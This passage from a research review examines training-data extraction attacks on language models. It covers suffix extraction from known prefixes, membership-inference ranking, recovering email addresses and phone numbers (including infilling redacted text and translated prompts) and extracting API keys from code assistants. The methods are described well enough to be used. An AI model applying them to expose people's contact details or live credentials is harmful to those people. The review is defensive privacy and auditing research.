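| Al-Kaswan and colleagues, classifier | 498 | 405 |
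| Zhang and colleagues, ranking by perplexity | 513 | 322 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Ethicist | 628 | 538 |

Progress with soft prompts has since been modest. In *CoSPED*, Yang, Fok and Thing (2025) tried 16 combinations of loss functions, including ones that concentrate on common or frequently mistaken tokens. Their best extraction rate on the benchmark was 65.2%. They had more effect with a defence, cutting the rate to 1.6% by directly editing the model's parameters.

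### What membership inference adds

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, from December 2025, reports that membership inference hardly helps with the attacker's second step, choosing the candidate that was in the training data. The researchers generated 20 candidates for each of 1,000 benchmark prefixes and ranked them by likelihood and by ten other scores. Ranking by likelihood put the correct suffix first for 50.8% of prefixes, and the best of the other scores did so for 51.0%. The lower-case comparison from the 2020 attack on GPT-2 reached only 43.7%. The conclusion held for models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, although the share recovered using likelihood rose from 19.8% to 70.6% across that range.

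Even the best combination chose a wrong suffix for nearly half the prefixes, so the attacker still has to decide which choices to trust. Membership inference was more useful for this. The most successful score, S-ReCaLL, compares a suffix's likelihood with and without the prefix in front of it, since a memorized suffix should become much more predictable after its own prefix. S-ReCaLL scored 87.9% at separating correct choices from wrong ones, compared with 82.6% for plain likelihood and 50% for guessing.

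For the 1,000 prefixes, this means sorting about 508 correct suffixes from 492 wrong ones. If the attacker sets the threshold so that 5% of the wrong suffixes pass, S-ReCaLL accepts about 208 correct suffixes and 25 wrong ones. Plain likelihood accepts about 189 correct ones at the same error rate. An attacker who wants to keep 95% of the correct suffixes must also accept 42% of the wrong ones with S-ReCaLL, or 52% with likelihood. A trained classifier that combined all the scores did slightly better, but it required labelled examples of correct and incorrect extractions, which a real attacker would rarely have.

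These results are much better than the near-chance scores from clean membership tests on ordinary text. The task is easier in one important way, because the attacker already knows the prefix is genuine and only has to tell the true ending from those the model made up. Some of the success may also be unrelated to memorization, since a classifier based only on which words occurred, without using the model, scored 64.2% on a larger set of 15,000 prefixes.

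### Measuring risk over repeated attempts

All these attacks return one answer per prefix, but an attacker who can check answers elsewhere may try many. Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n samples have at least probability p of producing its suffix. Rearranging the formula for repeated tries from the first section gives the number of samples needed when each succeeds with probability q:

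n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the bell ringers, unrestricted sampling gives q = 0.12, so it takes 18 samples to reach a 90% chance of success. Nucleus sampling raises q to 0.60, which reduces the number to three. The risk therefore depends on the sampling rule as well as the model. An auditor who has the passage can compute q in a single pass through the model, without drawing any samples.

Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, using top-k sampling with k = 40. The extractable share rose from 1.3% with greedy decoding to a maximum of 9.04% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 3.07% to 16.07% for Pythia 12B. These maximums assume no practical limit on the number of queries. Any suffix whose tokens all rank among the top 40 will eventually appear, so the maximum can include passages that would take too many queries to extract in practice.

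The greedy extraction rate can overstate the risk from an attacker who makes only a few attempts. An attacker sampling from Pythia 2.8B needs more than 169 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate if "extractable" means a 99.9% chance of success, and more than 17 if it means a 50% chance. Limiting repeated queries could therefore offer real protection, provided that users cannot select greedy decoding themselves.

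The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding, but for the same p, GPT-Neo had the higher rate with repeated sampling at every number of queries tested. A developer who ran only the greedy test would miss GPT-Neo's greater risk under repeated sampling and might release it as the safer model.

More attempts also give a model more chances to produce a suffix by luck. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside the training data. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 queries, Pythia 2.8B met the criterion for 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the matches, but spam and office email are different kinds of writing, so the matched comparisons described in the first section would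 be a stricter test.

Near matches also raise the measured risk, but they are harder to count. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion strings differ from the target in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues avoid checking them all by using a form of beam search that keeps the 20 most probable partial suffixes at each step. They then add up the probabilities of the final suffixes that are within five edits of the target. The result is a lower bound because the search can miss some near matches. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, while ordinary sampling can need about 100,000 samples for a reliable estimate.

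A passage counted as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. Over 50 tokens, this requires a high average probability per token, about 0.87. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, greedy decoding with exact matching found 0.61% extractable, compared with 2.57% found with near matches included.

### Attackers without the true prefix

In all these experiments, the attacker starts with the exact opening of a training passage, which real attackers may not have. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of suffixes recovered rose roughly linearly as the prefix grew from 10 to 50 tokens, so an attacker with only a fragment of the opening would recover much less. The 2025 experiments also used true prefixes, although their definition allows for suspected ones. Performance on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work from a paraphrase or a half-remembered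 sentence. The benchmark also guarantees that each prefix has a single continuation, whereas a common opening elsewhere can lead to many different endings.

The contest's organizers noted that many of the benchmark's prefixes are online and asked contestants not to search for them. A real attacker would search first, so extraction would reveal something new only if the rest of the text had since disappeared from the web or had never been there.

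An attacker who doesn't know which passages are memorized also faces many more false answers. Suppose only 1% of prefixes lead to a correct choice, which is closer to the rates for ordinary training text. If S-ReCaLL kept its error rates from the benchmark, it would accept about 4 correct suffixes and 50 wrong ones from 1,000 prefixes. This estimate is rough, because wrong answers might be easier to reject on ordinary text. Even so, the 89% accuracy of accepted answers on the benchmark depends heavily on which passages the organizers selected.

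Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset, can reduce how much of the original training data an attacker can recover. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, built a similar benchmark from Java code that appeared more than three times in the training data. They recovered 54.9% of its suffixes from the code model StarCoder2-15B, but only 23.5% after fine-tuning the model on 20,000 other Java files. Results from an original model may therefore overstate how much of that data can be extracted from a fine-tuned version.

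Fine-tuning data can be highly exposed to extraction. For the 2025 study of membership inference, researchers fine-tuned two small open models on Enron emails, including 2,000 that contained phone numbers. They then prompted each model with the text before each number and used greedy decoding. Llama 3.2 1B completed 33.5% of the numbers that occurred once in the dataset, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B completed 44.8%. For numbers that occurred five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. Training passed over the dataset three times, so even a number that occurred once was used in training three times.

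These rates come from emails that nobody had selected for being easy to extract, but the attack still needs the text before the number.

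## Recovering a person's contact details

An attacker can try to extract personal data from a language model in three ways. They can supply the text that preceded a detail in the training data and let the model continue, ask for a named person's details, or ask for contact details in general and keep whatever the model produces. The first method requires text that someone looking for a stranger's phone number will rarely have. The second requires only a name, and the third suits an attacker who doesn't care whose number they get. A model that leaks little under one method can leak a lot under another.

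### Context and names

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished memorization from association. In their terms, a model has memorized an email address if, under greedy decoding, it produces the address when prompted with a passage from the training data. It can associate the address with its owner if it does the same when given a prompt that an outsider could write, usually one containing the owner's name. A model that memorizes without associating might still leak addresses at random, but nobody could use it to look up a particular person's address.

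They tested three GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails. They left out addresses at Enron itself, because these so obviously followed the pattern of first name, dot, last name that a model could produce them without having memorized any. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, gave these results:

| What the attacker supplies | Correct addresses | Share |
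|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address | 285 | 8.80% |
| The 50 tokens before the address | 177 | 5.47% |
| The name, in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03% |
| The name, laid out like the header of a quoted email | 40 | 1.24% |
| The name, the domain and five examples from that domain | 1,200 | 37.06% |
| The same information, given to a simple rule instead of a model | 1,517 | 46.85% |

The header layout worked better than the plain sentence, but this may not show that the model associates names with addresses. Huang and colleagues had noticed the layout in the training data, and they concede that their definition of association, strictly applied, rules out such help. A shorter piece of the same header, containing the same name, produced no correct addresses. The longer version probably worked by prompting the model to complete memorized header lines. Its accuracy fell from 1.24% to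 0.19% when the researchers tested it on people whose addresses were not in the training data.

The rule in the last row applies the most common format among the five examples, such as initial plus surname, to the new name. It beat the model, so the model's 1,200 correct answers are poor evidence of memorization. Only 17 of them matched none of 28 standard formats. Even among the 285 addresses that the model produced from their original context, only 42 matched none.

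Huang and colleagues concluded that such models were "relatively safe" for any particular person. They also argued that an attacker who has found the text before an address can usually just read the address. That is true unless someone has removed the address from the attacker's copy.

### Filling in redacted documents

Courts, companies and government agencies sometimes release documents with the personal details blacked out. If a model has trained on the originals, an attacker can use it to try to fill the gaps. Lukas, Salem and colleagues described an attack of this kind, which they call reconstruction, in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. It works on ordinary language models, which only write from left to right:

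1. A separate, public model fills any other gaps in the passage with plausible words.
2. The target model generates many continuations of the text before the chosen gap, and a program that recognizes names and similar details collects candidates from them.
3. The attacker puts each candidate into the gap and computes the target model's perplexity on the whole passage, including the text after the gap.
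4. The candidate with the lowest perplexity is the answer.

Lukas and colleagues used the text on both sides of the gap and recovered up to ten times as many details as an earlier attack that used only the text before it. An attacker who already has a list of candidates can skip the second step.

Diffusion language models are a newer type that suits this task directly. They start from a text with blanks and fill these in over several steps, using the words on both sides. In May 2026, Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, reported experiments with two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 Enron emails, passing over the set five times. They then blanked out only the email address or phone number in a passage and had the model restore it. These are the shares that the models restored exactly:

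| Model | Email addresses, before and after fine-tuning | Phone numbers, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 1.4% → 40.5% | 0.3% → 28.9% |
| Dream-7B | 2.1% → 10.8% | 0.1% → 35.8% |

Wang and Asokan take the increase as confirmation that the models reproduced training text instead of guessing. The comparison controls for clues in the passage, which were the same before and after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on thousands of emails from one company can teach a model the company's address format and the opening digits of its phone numbers, which make guessing easier. A stricter control would use emails from the same company that were left out of the fine-tuning set. The increase is so large that better guessing seems unlikely to explain all of it, especially for phone numbers, but how much it explains is unknown.

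A near miss can also be useful to an attacker, who could try the remaining possibilities one by one. If outputs with up to two wrong tokens count as successes, LLaDA's score for phone numbers rises from 28.9% to 41.3%.

Ordinary models are no safer than LLaDA. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same emails, and it produced 35.9% of the email addresses from the preceding text alone, compared with 16.3% for LLaDA. When they sampled 16 candidates and ranked them using the text on both sides, as Lukas and colleagues had done, Llama 2's rate rose to 49.9%, higher than LLaDA's 40.5%. Redacting a document therefore gives limited protection if a model has already trained on the unredacted version and the attacker can query that model.

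### Asking for anyone's details

An attacker who will accept anybody's details does not need a document or a name. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on three collections: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and online reviews of healthcare providers. They sent each model 15,000 empty prompts and collected about 4 million tokens. The largest model in this test produced 23% of the personal details in the court cases, and 30% of the details it produced were real. For the Enron emails, it produced 7% of the personal details in the training set, and 35% of the details it produced were real. The researchers counted 21 kinds of identifying detail, including names, so these percentages cannot be compared directly with counts of email addresses. They excluded details that GPT-2 also produced without fine-tuning, such as the names of famous people.

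Longer attacks produced more real details but also a higher proportion of false ones. In the court cases, precision was 50% after 500,000 tokens and 30% after 4 million. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, reduced both the share recovered and the precision to about 3%.

Although this route can't single out a person, an auditor can use the same samples to estimate one person's exposure. Lukas and colleagues find the places where the model wrote a detail of the relevant type, such as somebody's name. At each place, they compute the probability that the model would have written the chosen person's name instead, then average the results. This gives an estimate even if that name never appears in the samples.

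Leaks of this kind do not require fine-tuning. In their blank-header experiment of May 2026, Makhlouf and colleagues used GPT-J 6B as released. Per 5,000 prompts, it produced 4,963 address-like strings, of which 374 (7.5%) were real Enron addresses. The share was 0.3% for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and 4.1% for Pythia 1.4B. Larger models therefore produced more real addresses partly because a larger share of their address-like strings were real.

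Unlike Huang and colleagues, Makhlouf and colleagues included addresses at Enron itself. A model could guess some of these by combining a common name with the company's address format, but the effect of repetition suggests that this was not the main cause of the recoveries. Such guesses should succeed more often for common names, regardless of how often the address occurred in the training data. Across all their runs, however, the recovery rate stayed below 1% for addresses that occurred up to 13 times and then climbed steeply. Addresses that occurred at least 14 times made up a fifth of the total but accounted for 83% of the recoveries. At the very least, the models must have memorized the names of frequent correspondents.

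Phone numbers show the same pattern. The models recovered 1.4% of the numbers that occurred once and 26.3% of those that occurred at least 46 times. Lucky guesses could account for only a small part of the 26.3%. Numbers in one office often share their first digits, so a model that had learned only those could guess the rest by chance, but it would do so about as often for rare numbers as for repeated ones.

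### Guesses from clues in the prompt

In January 2026, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argued that guesses from clues in the prompt explain most reported leaks of personal data. They measure these clues by how much of the answer the prompt already contains:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters that the detail shares with the prompt / length of the detail

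Before comparing the two, they convert everything to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, leaving out endings such as ".com", and then average the two scores in proportion to their lengths. This simplifies to:

email overlap = (shared run in the first part + shared run in the domain) / (length of the first part + length of the domain)

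Suppose that an attacker asks about an invented person with the words "The email of Tilda Quenby is". After the clean-up, this becomes "theemailoftildaquenbyis". Here are the scores for three addresses that she might have:

| Invented address | Shared run before the @ | Shared run in the domain | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| tilda.quenby@vmail.example | 11 of 11 | 4 of 5 | 15/16 = 0.94 |
| tilda.quenby@brassotter.example | 11 of 11 | 1 of 10 | 12/21 = 0.57 |
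| kipper73@brassotter.example | 1 of 8 | 1 of 10 | 2/18 = 0.11 |

The first part of the "vmail" address comes from the name, and four of the five letters in the domain appear in the word "email" in the prompt. A Gmail address would have the same score. Luo and colleagues suspect that this overlap is why English prompts containing the word "email" make models more likely to produce Gmail addresses. Nobody could work out the "kipper73" address from the name, so producing it correctly would be good evidence of memorization.

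Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The models' training data, a web collection called mC4, is public, so the researchers could look up real names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They tried all three routes. The largest model produced the following numbers of real details:

| Route | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
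| Continuing the 100 tokens before the detail | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Asking by name, sometimes with another detail about the person | 172 (0.06%) | 12 (under 0.01%) |
| Asking for any details | 140 | 2,074 |

The 527 email addresses that the model produced had an average overlap of 0.90 with their prompts, compared with 0.50 for those it failed to produce. When the researchers counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language, although the model completed one Belarusian address that had no measurable overlap with its prompt.

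Many of the correct phone numbers followed a prompt that already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. Half of them, 59 of 118, came from French text, which had many such near-duplicates. When asked for a person's details by name, the model produced 172 email addresses, of which 143 were Gmail addresses, typically made up of the person's name. The few phone numbers it produced this way all came from Russian text, and every prompt included an email address that contained the number.

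The general requests look less harmless because they produced 2,074 real phone numbers, a large absolute count. Chance matches could account for some of these, since Luo and colleagues drew 20,000 outputs per language for each type of detail. They call the leakage negligible because real details made up less than 0.3% of the output and many of the addresses were generic ones, such as an "info" mailbox.

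Their strongest evidence comes from running the same tests on 16,826 cases in which the person's details were not in the training data. At every level of overlap, the model succeeded about as often with these unseen details as with those from its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline for extraction in general, and by that standard the successes are not evidence of memorization.

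### How far the challenge reaches

Excluding details with high overlap removes genuine leaks along with guesses. The address at "brassotter" scores 0.57, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude it. But the prompt doesn't indicate where Tilda Quenby works, so a model that gave the right domain would probably have memorized something about her. The comparison with unseen details avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion for these three models.

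Other models may behave differently, because memorization varies widely with a model's size and family, and 13 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026. When Luo and colleagues supplied the original context or a name, they used only greedy decoding and stopped after 15 tokens, which could cut off a long address. They also did not test fine-tuned models, for which Wang and Asokan found much higher rates.

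In a partial repeat of the experiment on GPT-J 6B with the Enron emails, continuing the original text gave 333 correct addresses (0.95%), which again had a higher average overlap than the rest, 0.77 against 0.55. Asking by name gave 28. The same model produced hundreds of real addresses per run from blank headers, which contain no names, so a model can produce real addresses in bulk when the prompt contains almost nothing to copy. The tasks are different, though, since an output from a blank header counts as correct if it matches any of 86,689 real addresses, while a question about a person has only one right answer.

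Further evidence comes from a study of translated prompts. In October 2026, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took English web passages from the Pile that led up to an email address, a phone number or a Twitter username. They translated the 200 tokens before each detail into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and had seven models continue them. To check that the translations were not already in the training data, they searched the web for 200 passages of each type and found no exact matches. They also tested paraphrases, written by language models with instructions to keep every name, number and date. The table gives the number of correct answers from two of the seven models, out of 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers:

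| Model and detail | Original English | French translation | English paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, email addresses | 726 | 121 | 226 |
| GPT-J 6B, phone numbers | 495 | 18 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, email addresses | 329 | 195 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, phone numbers | 388 | 111 | 34 |

Nazare and colleagues interpret these results as memorization that crosses languages. GPT-J, which trained mostly on English, lost most of its correct answers after translation. The multilingual Llama model still produced 59% as many correct email addresses and 29% as many phone numbers. The researchers also found that, in four multilingual models, a faithful translation of a passage usually produced internal activations closer to the original's than an English paraphrase did, particularly in the middle layers. This fits their explanation but does not show that the similarity caused the leaks.

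The results are also consistent with Luo and colleagues' account, because names and digits stay the same in translation. A model that guesses an address from a name could do so equally well in French. Usernames, which often resemble names, transferred best. Llama 3.2 3B produced 91% as many from Italian prompts as from English ones. Nazare and colleagues did not measure overlap, so they can't tell guesses from memorized answers.

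The phone numbers, however, are hard to explain as guesses. GPT-J's correct answers fell from 495 to 18 when the prompts were translated into French. Translation left the digits in the prompts unchanged, so it should have made little difference if the model had been copying them. The model still wrote phone numbers in 1,547 of its French completions. Poor French could account for part of the fall, but not for the drop to 50 when the prompts were paraphrased in English. Most of the 495 correct answers therefore seem to have depended on the exact wording of the training text, as memorized answers would.

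This inference is weak in places because a paraphrase can end where a phone number would no longer naturally follow, and the language models that wrote the paraphrases may have dropped some clues. The German translations seem to have had a similar problem, since only 233 of GPT-J's completions contained any phone number. Calculating the overlap for each of these passages would test the inference more directly. For now, the evidence suggests that guessing explains most of the successes in the multilingual models that Luo and colleagues tested, but not most of GPT-J's phone numbers.

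The translation results matter for audits whichever explanation is right, because a developer who checks for leaks only in English could miss details that the same model outputs in French. Testing only the original wording would also teach the developer little about attackers who have to describe the context in their own words, and who would succeed much less often.

### Whether a correct guess does less harm

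How the model arrived at a number makes no difference to the person who receives unwanted calls or messages. Makhlouf and colleagues take this view, accepting that a model may have produced some of their verified addresses by following a common pattern but counting these as leaks because "either way a real person's contact detail is exposed".

However, an attacker gains less from a model's guess than from a memorized detail, because they may be able to make the same guess without the model. Anyone who knows Tilda Quenby's employer and its address format can work out her email address, and the simple rule that Huang and colleagues tested found the correct address for 47% of people. A model that only applies such a rule saves the attacker some effort. No such rule could produce "kipper73" or a private phone number. If a detail like that is no longer online, the model might be the only place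 where a stranger could find it.

The two cases also call for different remedies. Removing a record from the training data prevents a model from memorizing it, but the model may still guess the address from a naming convention. A filter that blocks personal addresses in the output could stop both memorized and guessed ones. Luo and colleagues warn that confusing guesses with memorization exaggerates the privacy risk and can misdirect efforts to reduce it. For example, a developer might edit a model to remove an address it had never stored, and find that the model still produces it.

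Memorized details can also cause harm by revealing where they came from. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a model trained on notes about cancer patients. If the model outputs a patient's name, an attacker who knows what the model was trained on learns that this person had cancer. A guessed name is not evidence of illness, but the attacker may be unable to tell that it was guessed and could wrongly conclude that the person had cancer.

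## Recovering passwords and access keys from code models

A model can often guess an email address from a person's name, but it has almost no chance of guessing an access key, a string of random characters that lets a program use an online service. A correct key is therefore much better evidence of memorization than a correct email address. Checking whether a key is correct is difficult, however, because the most direct way is to use it.

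### How credentials get into training data

A program that takes payments or sends text messages usually needs a key to identify itself to another company's service. Programmers are supposed to store the key separately, but many write it into the code itself, which is known as hard-coding. Some then upload the file to a public site such as GitHub, where developers of code models collect much of their training data. GitGuardian, which sells tools that search for exposed credentials, reported in *Yes GitHub Copilot can leak secrets* that 10 million new credentials appeared on GitHub in 2022, up from 6 million the year before. Specialists make this mistake too. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a technical employee of the AI company xAI had exposed one of the company's keys in a GitHub repository.

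Many of these credentials occur in several places, which makes them easier to extract. Schneier on Security's *Leaving Authentication Credentials in Public Code* reports that GitGuardian found almost 4,000 distinct credentials in PyPI, the official repository for Python packages, and that they occurred almost 57,000 times in total, or about 14 times each on average. Deleting a key from public code doesn't remove it from a model that has already been trained on that code. The key remains dangerous until its owner or the provider revokes it.

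### Easy to recognize, nearly impossible to guess

Many providers give their keys a fixed format. Suppose that an invented company, Fernlock, issues keys that begin with "fernlock_" and continue with 24 random characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter. With 62 possibilities for each character, the number of possible keys is

62²⁴ ≈ 1.04 × 10⁴³

Even if Fernlock had a billion active keys, a random string in the right format would have about a 1 in 10³⁴ chance of being one of them. Someone who tried a million strings a second for a year would have about a 3 in 10²¹ chance of finding one.

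The format makes candidates easy to find, because a simple program can pick out every string that begins with "fernlock_" and has the right length. But a model that has learned the format can produce any number of well-formed keys that Fernlock never issued.

Unlike access keys, passwords are usually chosen by people, so they have no fixed format, and many people choose the same ones. A model that fills in "sunshine" as a password has not necessarily memorized anyone's password, even if "sunshine" appears as a password in a real file.

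### Copilot and CodeWhisperer

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two commercial code-completion assistants, GitHub's Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer. They took 900 pieces of public code that contained keys of 18 types, deleted the keys, and had the assistants fill the gaps. They also deleted any other secrets in the code so that the assistants could not copy or imitate them. The experiment targeted credentials from the start, unlike the untargeted sampling of CodeParrot. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) also draws this distinction.

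The assistants often produced strings that were obviously not keys. Four filters removed strings that had the wrong format, too little variety, a recognizable pattern or common words in them. The second filter used Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the characters in a string are:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. If the random part of a Fernlock key were 24 sevens, its entropy would be 0. If it were 24 different characters, its entropy would be 4.58 bits, the maximum for that length. The first 24 letters of the alphabet in order would also score 4.58, so entropy alone cannot identify random strings, and the other filters are needed.

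These are the results, with percentages of all suggestions:

| | Copilot | CodeWhisperer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 8,127 | 736 |
| Passed the four filters | 2,702 (33.2%) | 129 (17.5%) |
| Matched public code on GitHub | 200 (2.5%) | 18 (2.4%) |

The filters checked only whether Copilot's 2,702 strings looked like keys, though many accounts treat them as working secrets. Only 7.4% of them, and 14% of CodeWhisperer's 129, matched strings in public code. The rest could be invented or come from code that is private or no longer online. Copilot produced 21 times as many plausible strings as CodeWhisperer, but the share of all suggestions that matched real code was about the same for both.

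The word "valid" probably caused some of the confusion. Huang, Li and colleagues used it for any string that passed the filters, as GitGuardian explains, although the same article later says that the assistants can suggest "valid and operational secrets". But the abstract of the version presented at a conference in July 2024 mentions "two valid credentials", meaning ones that worked when the researchers tried them. That abstract leaves out the figures 2,702 and 129, which remain in the paper's results.

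Both working credentials were test keys for the payment company Stripe and came from its own documentation. Programmers use test keys to test their software without making real payments, so these two gave access to nothing private. The researchers chose not to try more sensitive types of key, so nobody knows how many of the others worked.

In some matches, the assistant restored the exact key that the researchers had deleted, which an attacker with the original file would already have. In others, it supplied a key from a different repository, which is more worrying because the attacker may never have seen that repository.

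### Telling real keys from invented ones

A model's probabilities can help separate memorized keys from invented ones. If a model has never trained on a particular Fernlock key, the first ten random characters give it no information about the eleventh, so it can do no better than assign each of the 62 possible characters a probability of 1/62. Much higher probabilities suggest that the model has memorized the key or has started repeating itself.

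In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 311 real and 311 invented keys generated by the open model StarCoder2-15B. In real keys, the first few tokens usually had low probabilities, but the probabilities then rose quickly and stayed high. By the tenth token, the probabilities in real Google keys were above 0.9, while those in many invented keys were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Invented keys were also more likely to be repetitive, which lowers their entropy.

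Nie and colleagues used these differences to steer models towards memorized keys, a method that requires access to the models' probabilities. With 1,200 prompts for each of five open code models, they obtained 1,076 real keys, compared with 845 from ordinary beam search and 230 from the method Huang, Li and colleagues used. These totals are summed across the five models, so a key that two models produced may count twice. Stripe test keys were the most common type.

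Counting plausible keys would have given a misleading picture of which models leak most. StableCode-3B produced 509 plausible keys, 95 of them real, while StarCoder2-15B produced only 395, 210 of them real. In a further test with eight other types of key, the five models produced 1,139 plausible keys, of which only 81 were real. Those 81 belonged to three types and included 47 live Stripe keys, the type used for real payments. The models also produced 101 plausible GitHub access tokens, none of which proved to be real.

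High probabilities are evidence that a model memorized a string, but the string may never have been a real password or key. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had memorized a sample key, labelled as an example, and the scoring method misclassified its tokens as part of a real secret. Largely for this reason, only 47% of the tokens that the method classed as real for this model belonged to real keys, compared with 90% for StarCoder2-15B. Amazon's cloud keys are common on GitHub, but the models produced few real ones, probably because the models had mostly memorized widely shared examples.

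### Models that return only text

Many commercial services return text without the probabilities behind it. In September 2026, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, reported a method that needs only the text. They first tried it on three open models that they had fine-tuned on code containing keys from five providers, 100 from each. The table gives the average number recovered per provider:

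| Fine-tuned model | Direct querying | New method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.2 | 49.4 |

The new method made a modest gain, finding five to seven more keys per hundred. Results varied much more between providers than between methods. Across the three models, the new method recovered 56 to 65 of the 100 Google keys but only 6 to 17 of the OpenAI keys. Most of the plausible candidates were still false. Even with prompts close to the training code, only about 24% of the candidate Google keys and about 2% of the candidate OpenAI keys were real.

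These rates are weak evidence of how much commercial models leak, because models readily memorize fine-tuning data. The paper describes the 500 keys both as "valid" keys the researchers collected and as keys they generated and kept private. Both descriptions would be accurate if the researchers created the keys through their own accounts, and the experiment would then have put nobody else's credentials at risk.

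Zhao and colleagues then applied the method to three deployed models. Alibaba's Qwen3-27B produced two keys for services of the AI company DeepSeek and one for Google's. OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two. The researchers masked all six in print. Each full key matched public code on GitHub, which practically rules out lucky guesses. The matches do not show that the keys still worked or that they were ever private. A system that can search the web while it answers could also find a key it had not memorized, so a strict test would have to rule out web search. The paper presents the six keys as representative examples, so they are evidence that such leaks occur, but not of how often they do.

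Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, give a better idea of how few plausible credentials are real. In May 2026, they reported tests of three OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models, all older than the strongest models now in use. A language model first screened the candidates for plausibility. The researchers then kept those with between 1 and 100 matches on GitHub, and two of them read the matching code to rule out documentation, test data and fictitious examples. These are the average numbers per model:

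| Credential and model family | Plausible | 1 to 100 matches | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, OpenAI | 132.3 | 25.0 | 12.7 |
| Passwords, DeepSeek | 109.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Secret keys, OpenAI | 181.3 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Secret keys, DeepSeek | 301.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Between 2% and 10% of the plausible credentials remained after filtering, including 7.4% for Copilot. For the OpenAI models, about half of the passwords that matched public code failed the human check, compared with less than a fifth of the keys. We would expect this difference if passwords often match by coincidence, but the DeepSeek models did not show it. The upper limit of 100 matches also helps remove false positives, since a string that appears in thousands of files is unlikely to be anyone's secret.

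### Trying the key or searching for it

In July 2021, soon after Copilot's release, one user reported that it had suggested a link to an Airbnb test server and that the key in the link "still works". The post, which *GitHub Copilot and API Keys* (2021) reproduces, adds that the link stopped working when the user changed the key. Changing the key was a sensible control, because it showed that the server did not accept just any string. But the test also meant using a key without knowing whether its owner had leaked it or had made it public on purpose.

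Researchers who extract credentials have to decide whether to do the same. The four studies made different choices:

| Study | Tried keys on live services | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and colleagues | Only low-risk keys, such as test keys | Search of public code |
| Nie and colleagues | Yes, where this was possible | Search of public code, excluding sample keys |
| Ge and colleagues | No | Search of public code, then human review |
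| Zhao and colleagues | No | Search of public code |

Nie and colleagues sent connection requests to the services and recorded whether each service accepted the key. They say they used the keys only to check authenticity. Such a request need not read any private data, and it shows whether a thief could use the key today, which a search can't show.

Using a stranger's key without permission is still unauthorized access, however little the researcher does with it. The owner may be unable to tell it from an attempted theft, and the researcher cannot always know beforehand what the key opens. Zhao and colleagues made no live requests, citing academic ethics. Huang, Li and colleagues reduced the risk by trying only keys that were unlikely to give access to anything sensitive. However, test keys are among the most likely to be public on purpose, as both of their working ones were, so a success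 is weak evidence about the danger from other keys.

A live request is also a poor test of memorization. If an owner cancels a key after a model has trained on it, the service will reject the key even if the model reproduces it perfectly. Nie and colleagues therefore searched GitHub for any key that they could not confirm with a live request. A match shows that the model has reproduced a random key from public code, provided that the researchers exclude sample keys and the model could not have looked the key up.

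A search misses the keys most useful to an attacker. It can confirm only keys that are still public, which an attacker could find without the model. If an owner deleted a key from GitHub but never cancelled it, a search would find no match and the researchers would count it as unconfirmed or invented. Nie et al. and Ge et al. both describe their counts as lower bounds for this reason. Searching also sends the candidate to another company. Ge et al. sometimes searched for only a distinctive part of a string, which reveals less of it.

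Criminals don't face this dilemma, because they can try every candidate, and a program could test all 2,702 strings quickly. Because the researchers don't try the keys, they can't be certain how many work, but a thief can find the working ones just as easily. That doesn't justify trying the keys, because the company that issued a key can check it against its own records without logging in to the customer's account. Researchers can freely run live tests on keys made through their own accounts, but those tests can't show which other people's keys a commercial model has memorized.

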